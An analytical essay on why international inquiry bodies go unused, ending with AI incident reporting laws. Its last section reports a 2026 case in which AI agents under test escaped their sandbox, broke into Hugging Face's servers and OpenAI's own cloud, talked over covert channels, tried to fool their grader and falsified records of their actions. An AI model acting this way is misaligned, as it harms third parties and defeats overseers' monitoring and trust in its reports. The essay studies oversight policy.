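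Few accidents are bad enough to meet this condition, which partly explains why the convention is so little used. But the state responsible is also the first to judge whether it has to notify anyone. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none acknowledged a release. Scientists later traced the material to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health, so the state responsible may not have had a legal duty to report the release.

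### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

In late 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update of Orion, network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the hackers used it to enter at least nine federal agencies. In May 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Supporters of such a board had long admired American air accident investigations.

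Biden's order required the secretary of homeland security to convene the board after any cyber incident for which the government had formed a special coordination group. Even these mandatory reviews therefore depended on officials first deciding to form a group. The president or the secretary could also send the board other cases. The board could recommend improvements but could not compel anyone to make them.

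The order directed the board to review the SolarWinds attack first, but the board never reviewed it. When the Department of Homeland Security launched the board in February 2022, the department instead assigned it a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, free software used in a great many products. Officials argued that others had already studied SolarWinds thoroughly and that Log4j was more urgent. That argument was reasonable, but the board went on to do two more reviews, neither of them on SolarWinds. Nobody outside the administration could insist that it review SolarWinds. Such a review would also have had to examine federal agencies' failure to notice the hackers, and senior officials from some of the government's security agencies sat on the board.

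The board completed three reviews, according to Gizmodo. The first, in July 2022, warned that vulnerable copies of Log4j could remain in use for a decade or longer. The board knew of no major attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it found that nobody had reliable figures on how often hackers had used it.

The second review, in 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. The group had broken into large technology companies with simple methods, such as persuading phone companies to transfer an employee's number to the hackers, who then received the employee's login codes. The board recommended that companies stop relying on codes sent by text message.

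The board's third report, in April 2024, was far more critical of a single company than the first two. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. It also established that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

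The board achieved this without subpoena power, so companies could refuse to supply documents or witnesses. In 2023 the administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. Microsoft cooperated, probably in part because the federal government was both a victim and a major customer. A company with less government business would have had less to lose by refusing.

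The board's private members had the expertise it needed, but many worked for companies that competed with, supplied or advised those under review. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft, and she did not take part in the Microsoft review. Recusal deals with the most obvious conflicts, but it removes experts from the cases they may understand best. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 2024 called for stronger safeguards against conflicts and clearer rules for choosing cases.

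By late 2024 the board had begun to examine Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had entered the networks of American telephone companies. The intrusions affected up to eight companies and exposed data about the calls and messages of millions of Americans, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of homeland security issued a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The memo did not name the board, but the dismissals included its members.

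According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said that the Salt Typhoon review was still at an early stage and that the board had needed a few years to settle its working methods. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any successors would have to start again. The department told outgoing members that they could reapply. In the blog post *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of a different committee at the department predicted that the new committees would tell the government what it wanted to hear.

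The memo covered every advisory committee, so it does not show that the administration wanted to stop this particular review, but it stopped the review anyway. An executive order had created the board, so the next administration could dismiss all its members on its first day without asking Congress. By contrast, a statute sets the duties of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. Trump dismissed its vice chairman in 2025, but its duty to investigate remained. Since the cyber board lost its members, some in Congress have proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents.

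### Decisions, evidence and protection for those who report

| | Air accidents | Disease outbreaks | US cyber board, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to start | Nobody, because the accident creates the duty | The affected state, or the WHO after an unofficial report | The president or homeland security officials |
| Who controls the evidence | The state where the accident happened | The affected state | The companies and agencies involved |
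| What they must keep | Wreckage, flight recorders and other evidence | No specific evidence for an outside inquiry | Nothing specifically for the board |
| Protection for those who report | Limits on the use of statements and recordings | The WHO may keep a source confidential when justified | Mainly confidential handling of information |

When a crash automatically triggers an investigation, governments avoid the political difficulty of asking for one, because the investigation does not imply that anyone has done wrong. The WHO's system achieves some of this by making requests for verification routine. The American board had neither an automatic trigger nor a routine request, so officials had to single out an incident, and the companies involved could reasonably see this as criticism.

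Aviation also has better evidence because other ICAO rules require large aircraft to carry flight recorders, which are already recording when an accident happens. After a crash, the state must protect the wreckage and photograph anything that might disappear.

The health regulations require governments to share information, but they do not create a comparable record for outside investigators. On 3 January 2020, the day China first replied to the WHO, its National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy samples of the new virus. China later said it had done this for biological safety, but outside scientists could not examine the samples that laboratories destroyed.

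The Microsoft case shows that cyber investigators depend on records that companies choose to keep. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed email logs, which many other customers did not have. Microsoft later made more of these logs available at no extra charge. But it had not kept the older logs that might have shown how the hackers stole the key, so although it cooperated, it could not answer the board's most important question.

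People who know what went wrong also need to feel safe saying so. Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and private medical information for any purpose other than accident investigation. ICAO warns that without such protection, people may stop speaking openly to investigators. A national authority can allow another use only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Because of this exception, a pilot cannot be certain that a court will never hear a cockpit recording.

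The United States has separate channels for reporting mistakes that do not cause an accident. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for aviation workers. They cite an estimate that the regulator's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Bird strikes are easier to get reported than most incidents because pilots are rarely blamed for them.

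Wei and Heim argue that one system can seldom serve both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. They suggest a separate system for each. Aviation comes close to this, since prosecutors and courts can still pursue a reckless airline but have to build much of their case themselves.

For outbreaks, the WHO can keep a source's identity confidential, but it cannot protect doctors from their own governments. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease in a private chat. Li died of COVID-19 the following month.

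The American cyber board could promise companies discretion, but the executive order that created it could not protect them from lawsuits or regulators. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its head of security over what they had told investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. Any company lawyer deciding how much to tell a voluntary inquiry would have known about the case, although it did not arise from the board's work.

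## What determines whether an inquiry body is used

An air crash starts an investigation automatically, but most international inquiries begin only when a government or an official decides to request one. That decision depends on the rules of the procedure and on what the requester expects to gain or lose. The table compares the main procedures as of late 2026. The last column is only a rough guide to how active each one is, because an OSCE mission can finish in three weeks, while the UN commission on Syria has been working since 2011.

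| Procedure | Who can start it | Who can block it | Consent of the inspected party | Cost to the requester | Main substitutes | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague commissions of inquiry | Both parties, by agreement | Either party | Needed each time | Shared expenses, scrutiny of its own conduct | Diplomacy, arbitration, national inquiries | 5 under the Permanent Court of Arbitration |
| International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission | A warring party, or any declaring state if both sides have declared | An accused state that has not declared | By declaration or case by case | Advance payment, counter-requests, a secret report | UN inquiries, the Moscow Mechanism, courts | No inquiries, 2 good-offices missions |
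| Chemical weapons challenge inspections | Any member | 31 of the 41 Council members | Given on joining | Open accusation, exposed intelligence, retaliation | OPCW missions, technical visits, public accusations | None |
| Nuclear special inspections | The IAEA's director general | In practice, the inspected state | Given on joining, but the state can still refuse entry | A crisis with the inspected state | Complementary access, voluntary visits | 1 demand to see undeclared sites, 1 by invitation, 3 earlier at declared sites |
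| Biological weapons consultative meetings | Any member | Nobody, but the accused state can block a conclusion | Not needed | Open accusation | Public accusations | 2 |
| Biological weapons complaints | Any member | Any permanent member of the Security Council, or a lack of nine votes | Not needed to open an inquiry | Open accusation, probable defeat | Public accusations | 1 complaint, no investigation |
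| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Any UN member | The Secretary-General | Needed for access | Low for the victim of an attack | OPCW missions | Several in the 1980s, 2 in 1992, 1 in 2013 |
| WTO panels | Any member | Nobody, after one refusal | Given on joining | Lawyers, trade friction | Talks, questions in committees | 322 panels, 1995–2024 |
| WTO Permanent Group of Experts | A panel, or a government asking about its own subsidy | Nobody | Not relevant | Loss of control over the answer | The panel's own judgment | None by 2009 |
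| UN commissions of inquiry | Usually a majority of the Human Rights Council | A majority | Not needed | Lobbying for votes | Reports by human rights groups, courts | About 85 since 1963 |
| OSCE Moscow Mechanism | The host state, or ten members | Nobody | Not needed | Open accusation, travel and translation | UN commissions | 18 since 1992 |
| Air accident investigations | Nobody, because the accident creates the duty | Nobody, but a state can neglect the work | Given on joining | None | Criminal inquiries | 214 for airline accidents, 2018–22 |
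| WHO outbreak verification | The WHO or the affected state | Nobody, but the state can refuse a visit | Needed for a visit | Loss of the state's goodwill | Press and laboratory reports | Routine, with no comparable total |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | The president or the homeland security secretary | The same officials | Not needed, but companies could refuse to help | Friction with companies and agencies | Private and company investigations | 3 completed reviews |

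### The requester's choice

Suppose a government suspects another of a violation and is thinking of requesting an inspection. Let *a* be the chance that the inspectors get timely access, and *q* the chance that they find proof once they are inside. Proof is worth *B* to the government. A clean report costs it *L*, because the suspect can then claim to be innocent. Whatever the inspectors find, the request also costs *K* in exposed intelligence and retaliation. If a refusal of access counts as zero, the expected gain from asking is

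*a*[*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*] − *K*.

The government asks the body to investigate only if this gain exceeds both zero and *S*, the gain from its best substitute, such as publishing its evidence or supporting an ad hoc inquiry.

The following numbers are invented. With *a* = 0.8, *q* = 0.4, *B* = 100, *L* = 60 and *K* = 15, the gain is 0.8 × (40 − 36) − 15 = −11.8, so the government does not ask. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

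| Change to the invented example | Gain from asking |
|---|---|
| None | −11.8 |
| Access is certain (*a* = 1) | −11.0 |
| The request costs nothing (*K* = 0) | 3.2 |
| A clean report does no harm (*L* = 0) | 17.0 |
| Proof is more likely (*q* = 0.7) | 26.6 |

Guaranteed access hardly helps in this example, because an inspection that will probably find nothing has little value even if the inspectors get in. Knowing better where to look makes the biggest difference. At *q* = 0.7, the government would request an inspection if it had no alternative, but it would still prefer a substitute worth 30. If *K* then fell from 15 to 10, the gain from the inspection would rise to 31.6, and the government would request it instead of using the substitute.

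Governments cannot measure these quantities, but they are clearly more favourable for the procedures that are used often. A WTO panel needs no access to a guarded site because it can read the disputed law. UN and OSCE investigators can interview people who have fled, so they can keep working even if a border is closed. At the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, *B* is small for a government that wants to expose its enemy, because the enemy can keep the report secret.

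### Who raises the alarm

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in how Congress supervises federal agencies, which know much more about their own work than Congress does. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress actively examines what the agencies are doing. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on citizens and interest groups to report problems, which takes less work for Congress because others do the watching.

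Routine nuclear and chemical inspections look for violations without waiting for a report, as police patrols do. WTO complaints and challenge inspections are like fire alarms, since they work only if somebody notices a violation and is willing to report it.

Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, applied this idea to treaties by asking whether the victims of a violation can easily tell who has harmed them, and whether their own government will act for them. An exporter notices a new trade barrier and can usually persuade its government to complain. Victims of torture know who is responsible, but it is often their own government, so they depend on human rights groups to publicise the abuse. A secret weapons programme may have no visible effect for years, so states need an organisation to look for it. Dai therefore warned against copying an inspection system from one field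 to another where states have different incentives.

On this view, challenge inspections rely on members to report violations that most of them cannot detect. Only a few governments have intelligence services that could find a hidden chemical weapons plant, and those governments also risk revealing the most secrets by reporting one. Syria's chemical attacks were visible to everyone, but a challenge inspection could not have established who was responsible.

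An alarm is also less useful if nobody trusts the person who raises it. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews a model of American courts in which a dissenting judge alerts the Supreme Court to bad decisions. If the judge dissents too readily, the Supreme Court starts to ignore the warnings. In the paper's own analysis of elections, a challenger's accusations help voters only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Russia's biological weapons complaint in 2022 came from a government with an obvious interest in the result, and other governments could not easily check it. A WTO complainant is just as self-interested, but the panel can check its claim by looking up the tariff.

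### The price of revealing intelligence

A government that knows about a violation may still keep quiet because disclosure has two conflicting effects, as Carnegie and Carson explain in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Disclosing evidence can put pressure on the violator, which is *B* in the formula. A large part of *K* is the risk that the evidence also shows the violator how the government found out, so that the violator changes its communications, moves its equipment or arrests an informant.

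In 1978, the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing the information would help other countries act against Pakistan, but withheld it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had publicised its intelligence about Soviet missiles. Five months after the crisis, the director of the CIA wrote that such disclosures had harmed American intelligence collection.

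Removing the sensitive details before publication often doesn't work, because investigators may need those details and other governments have good reason to doubt an interested party that offers only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can receive secret evidence, check it and publish only the result. It needs secure storage and a reputation for impartiality, but its security need not be perfect. An official told them that member states expected a few governments to break into some of the organisation's computer systems. The systems were still useful because they kept the material from everyone else.

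There is some evidence that protecting intelligence encourages governments to share it. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that better protection at the IAEA led governments to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers intelligence critical to verification, although sharing it creates risks for the agencies that supply it and the organisations that receive it.

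The rules for challenge inspections make such protection difficult. A government that wants an inspection must make the request itself and send it to all the members of the Executive Council, some of whom may be friendly to the suspected government. By contrast, a government can brief the IAEA in private, and the agency then decides whether to ask for access in its own name.

Sometimes a government believes that exposing a violation would do more harm than good. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to show that American leaders concealed other countries' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and that exposing it would lead more countries to break the rules. Publicity could frighten a country's neighbours into seeking their own weapons, and could make violations seem common and therefore less shameful. In such cases *B* is negative,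 and improving the inspection procedure would not produce a request.

### What a refusal reveals

The formula counts a refusal as zero, but a refusal can be useful to the requester. If *R* is its value, the expected gain becomes

*a*[*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*] + (1 − *a*)*R* − *K*.

In the first invented example, a request would be worthwhile only if *R* were more than 59. With *q* = 0.7, an *R* of just over 17 would be enough to beat the substitute worth 30.

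A refusal helps the requester if it breaks a rule, as North Korea's did in 1993. Refusing a Fact-Finding Commission inquiry helps the requester much less, because many states can lawfully decline one.

A refusal may also be evidence of guilt, depending on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a suspected state is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If half of guilty states refuse inspectors and only a tenth of innocent ones do, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 50 to 83 per cent. If four-tenths of innocent states refuse, the probability rises only to 56 per cent.

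Innocent states sometimes refuse inspection because inspectors may learn more than whether a state is keeping the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to be likely to detect secret weapons work, or the other side will not trust the agreement. But if it reveals too much about a country's defences, that country has reason to abandon the agreement, so sometimes no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

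Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Because of the obstruction, the inspections never convinced other governments that Iraq had permanently given up its weapons programmes, and this contributed to the war in 2003.

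The trade-off is less severe when governments can check compliance from outside. Between the world wars, the most successful arms agreement limited the construction of large warships, which states could monitor through espionage. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. A further complication, examined in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), is that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states want to restrict the weapons without giving up the civilian benefits.

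Coe and Vaynman mainly explain why states make so few arms control agreements, not why they leave existing inspection powers unused. But a party requesting an inspection faces the same problem. If even an innocent state would probably keep inspectors out, a request is less likely to succeed and a refusal is weaker evidence of wrongdoing.

### Seven explanations and their exceptions

The need for consent is the most familiar explanation for why investigative bodies go unused. It clearly limited the Hague commissions and the Fact-Finding Commission, because most accused states could decline an inquiry. But it cannot explain why challenge inspections go unused. States consent to those in advance, which removes an obstacle but does not give anyone a reason to request one.

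Gatekeepers matter most when they are the accused state or its allies. Braverman notes that the Security Council's power to investigate has fallen into disuse, while the Human Rights Council, where no state has a veto, has created more than four times as many inquiries. Similarly, trade complaints rose after the creation of the WTO, when governments lost the ability to block rulings against them. But the Human Rights Council is also the main exception to any simple rule against gatekeepers, because it is one of the busier bodies even though each of its inquiries has to win a vote. That is a much higher barrier than a challenge inspection faces. Supporters of an inquiry can often win a majority, but a government is unlikely to vote for an investigation of itself.

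Fear of the consequences of making an accusation explains more of the cases in which these bodies go unused. The IAEA prefers complementary access to special inspections mainly for this reason. Trapp and Tang believe that a similar fear deterred members of the Chemical Weapons Convention even from asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member. They suggest that members were also used to deciding by consensus and may have worried that a formal request could lead to sanctions.

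No member had used this milder procedure when Trapp and Tang wrote in 2021, but France and other members made a joint request for clarification on 5 March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Governments share the political burden of a joint request, and they can ask for an explanation without knowing where a weapon is hidden.

Still, some procedures go unused even though they involve no accusation. For example, a confidential opinion from the WTO's Permanent Group of Experts was probably of too little use to the government that would receive it.

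Governments often used substitutes for challenge inspections. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the president to report to Congress every year on other countries' compliance. The government publishes an unclassified version, which lets the United States accuse another member without asking inspectors to test the accusation. Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury poisoning but invited OPCW experts to Britain instead of formally challenging Russia under the treaty.

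Ukraine also preferred another procedure to a challenge inspection in 2025, after Dutch and German intelligence agencies said they had evidence that Russia was using banned chemical weapons widely along the front. Ukraine asked the OPCW's governing body to set up an investigation, CBW Magazine (2025) reported. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, invited Ukraine to discuss the proposal with other members, a majority of whom might have to support it. A challenge inspection would have needed no majority, but inspecting one site is a poor way to investigate attacks along a long front.

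Substitutes do not always reduce demand for an inquiry body. States have used the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism six times for the war in Ukraine since 2022, although a UN commission was investigating the same war. A short OSCE mission can answer a narrow question within weeks, so it adds to the UN's work instead of replacing it.

An automatic trigger starts an inquiry without a request, so nobody has to weigh the drawbacks of asking for one. It works very well for air accidents but would not work for a secret stockpile, because there is no visible event to start the inquiry. WTO panels are the strongest evidence that a procedure can be used often without an automatic trigger, since governments have filed hundreds of complaints.

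Routine contact probably made special requests seem less hostile in European military inspections and the WHO's questions about outbreaks. But the OPCW's many routine inspections have not made challenge inspections more acceptable. Routine inspections cover sites that governments have declared, whereas a challenge inspection suggests that a government has hidden something. The IAEA reviews each country as a whole and draws a conclusion about it every year. Trapp and Tang note that the OPCW has no equivalent, so its staff have no regular occasion to raise doubts about a particular country.

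Funding has the weakest connection with requests. The Human Rights Council kept creating inquiries during the UN's cash crisis in 2025. Since 2003, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have repeatedly asked the OPCW's staff to stay ready for a challenge inspection and to report any problems, and the OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness. Confidence in an organisation may matter more than its budget. In 2002, Arms Control Today's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* quoted a US official as saying the government had identified "some candidates" for inspection. Asked why the government had not requested one, John Bolton called the OPCW "a very troubled organization".

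### Can an idle body deter violations?

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on people to report misconduct, can prevent misconduct even when no one reports any, because officials who expect to be reported may behave better. Defenders of challenge inspections similarly argue that the inspections can deter violations even when no one requests one. Deterrence depends on how likely a potential violator thinks a request is.

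Let *r* be the chance that somebody asks for an inspection, *P* the penalty if inspectors find proof, and *G* the gain from the violation. Ignoring any penalty for refusing access, the threat deters a violator who compares only these amounts if

*r* × *a* × *q* × *P* > *G*.

With an invented penalty of 100, and *a* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7 as before, the expected penalty is 56 if a request is certain, but 2.8 if only one violation in twenty leads to a request. The OPCW can support *a* and *q* by keeping its inspectors ready, but only member states can make *r* credible, and their inaction over Syria made it less credible.

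The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from the IAEA. Carnegie and Carson found fewer suspected nuclear facilities after protection of intelligence improved, which suggests that governments respond to a higher risk of exposure. But the IAEA sends inspectors into the field throughout the year, so the finding is evidence that an active organisation with good information deters governments, not that an unused procedure does.

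Deterrence could still exist where nobody can observe it, because a government that dropped a weapons plan for fear of inspectors would have no reason to admit it. But if governments that learn of violations conceal them, as American leaders sometimes did, outsiders will overestimate how well a treaty is working. For chemical weapons and the laws of war, the known violations are already evidence against deterrence.

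### The limits of a small sample

Fourteen procedures are too few to show which of seven factors matters most. Even if each factor were only present or absent, they could combine in 128 ways. The factors also tend to occur together. WTO disputes, for example, usually involve public evidence, modest stakes and no veto over panels, so each factor's contribution is hard to isolate. The cases are not independent either, since the war in Ukraine accounts for much of the recent activity at the OSCE and for the only biological weapons complaint to the Security Council.

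The sample is also hand-picked. It includes procedures well known for being idle or busy and leaves out many that are neither. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, was more systematic and coded how nearly 200 treaties provide for information. A similar survey of how often states use such provisions would be more reliable than this comparison, but it would need an estimate of suspected violations under each treaty.

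The requester's formula can easily be fitted to any decision afterwards, because nobody outside a government can observe *B*, *L* or *K*. It is more useful for predicting changes. For example, requests should become more common when journalists publish evidence that governments would otherwise have to reveal themselves. Sudan fits this prediction only in part, because requests for an explanation followed the press reports, but no known request for an inspection did.

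### Which factors matter most

The most informative comparisons are between similar procedures, or between different periods of the same one. They suggest that use depends mostly on how much a state stands to lose by accusing another, compared with the value of the likely result. This balance is the main difference between special inspections and complementary access. It also helps explain why no state requested an inquiry from the Fact-Finding Commission between 2014 and 2019, when Russia and Ukraine had both accepted its authority. The rules of the Moscow Mechanism hardly changed in 2022, but the war gave governments much more reason to use it and less reason to worry about offending Russia.

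The next factor is whether the accused state can stop an inquiry. Trade complaints rose after the accused state lost its veto, although states had also used the procedure under the old rules. None of the busiest procedures today lets the accused state prevent an inquiry from starting. Consent requirements and gatekeepers matter mainly because they can give the accused state that power.

An automatic trigger may have a larger effect than either, but the evidence comes almost entirely from aviation, where accidents are hard to hide and nearly every country wants to prevent the next one. Substitutes rank lower because they sometimes replace a standing body and sometimes work alongside it. Routine contact seems to help only when it already includes the kinds of visits or questions that would otherwise cause offence. Funding explains the least about whether anyone asks for an inquiry, although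 it has a large effect on whether investigators finish one.

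## Reporting and investigating AI incidents today

In most of the frequently used procedures described so far, the accused party has no say in whether an inquiry starts. Rules on AI incidents, by contrast, mostly rely on the company whose system caused the incident to notice it, decide whether the law covers it and report it, although that company often has the most to lose from an investigation.

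Rules requiring AI incident reports are new. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required them for general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. California passed a law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. The first serious test came in July 2026, when AI systems being tested by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's computers. None of these laws required an independent investigation.

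### Who discovered the Hugging Face breach

From 11 July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Agents are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit security flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

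Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July it announced the breach and said it had informed law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert, on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and on 21 July it said so publicly (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

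In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But the internal alert came three days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to respond. In May, staff had seen agents exchanging messages through an improvised channel and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

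The breach came to light quickly because the victim was a technology company with its own security team. In another case that year, OpenAI agents passed messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki for two months, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers eventually found them, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

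OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the terms. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their own estimate.

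The researchers received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. They found that some 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

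The investigation excluded the warning signs in May, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned remedies. It also excluded an intrusion on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but pointed out that it barely covered OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

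*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* contradicted OpenAI on the agents' motive and stated that the redactions, except where it noted otherwise, had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A LessWrong commenter therefore went too far in arguing that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. But OpenAI did decide which questions the researchers could ask, much as Iran did when it investigated its own downing of flight PS752.

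OpenAI answered some of the remaining questions, including when it first saw warning signs, in a 37-page report published on the same day in August as theirs. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not disclose the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how far they encouraged the attack. There is also no independent account of why staff let the test continue in June, or of whether the new safeguards are adequate.

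Several officials have opened ad hoc inquiries. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. California's attorney general announced an investigation. On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley began another, while Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report. A subpoena can force a company to produce documents, but a company preparing for a possible prosecution has little reason to volunteer anything else.

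### Why California did not require a report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

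The law lists four kinds of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of them require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

The fourth kind requires no harm. It occurs only when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

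California's AI law excludes only tests meant to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion does not cover its test, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it does.

In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted whether the condition on deception was met, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had done so. The agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the researchers assessed contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the grader, so lawyers could still argue over whether they had deceived OpenAI. The condition on catastrophic risk is even harder to meet. But Snow had announced the state's conclusion 16 days before the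 evidence of falsification became public. Arnold and Llerena mainly criticise California for expecting developers to settle such questions before they report, when reports are meant to help settle them.

The narrow scope was partly a political choice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes it would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill, but since the breach it has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

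### The rules side by side

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that the New York law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

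| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who must report | Timing | Required investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury, death, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026; 15 days after discovery | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Large frontier developers | From January 2027; 72 hours | None |
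| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Frontier developers | From January 2027 | None after an incident, but yearly audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026; "without undue delay" | No independent inquiry, but regulators can demand information |
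| EU code of practice | Includes cybersecurity breaches | Companies that sign the code | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | No independent inquiry |

In California, members of the public can also report a critical safety incident, according to the summary of *SB 53*. Hugging Face could have reported the breach this way, but only if it qualified as one. A report doesn't entitle the victim to an investigation. Hugging Face had the strongest reason of anyone to want an investigation, but at first the police were the only official body it could turn to.

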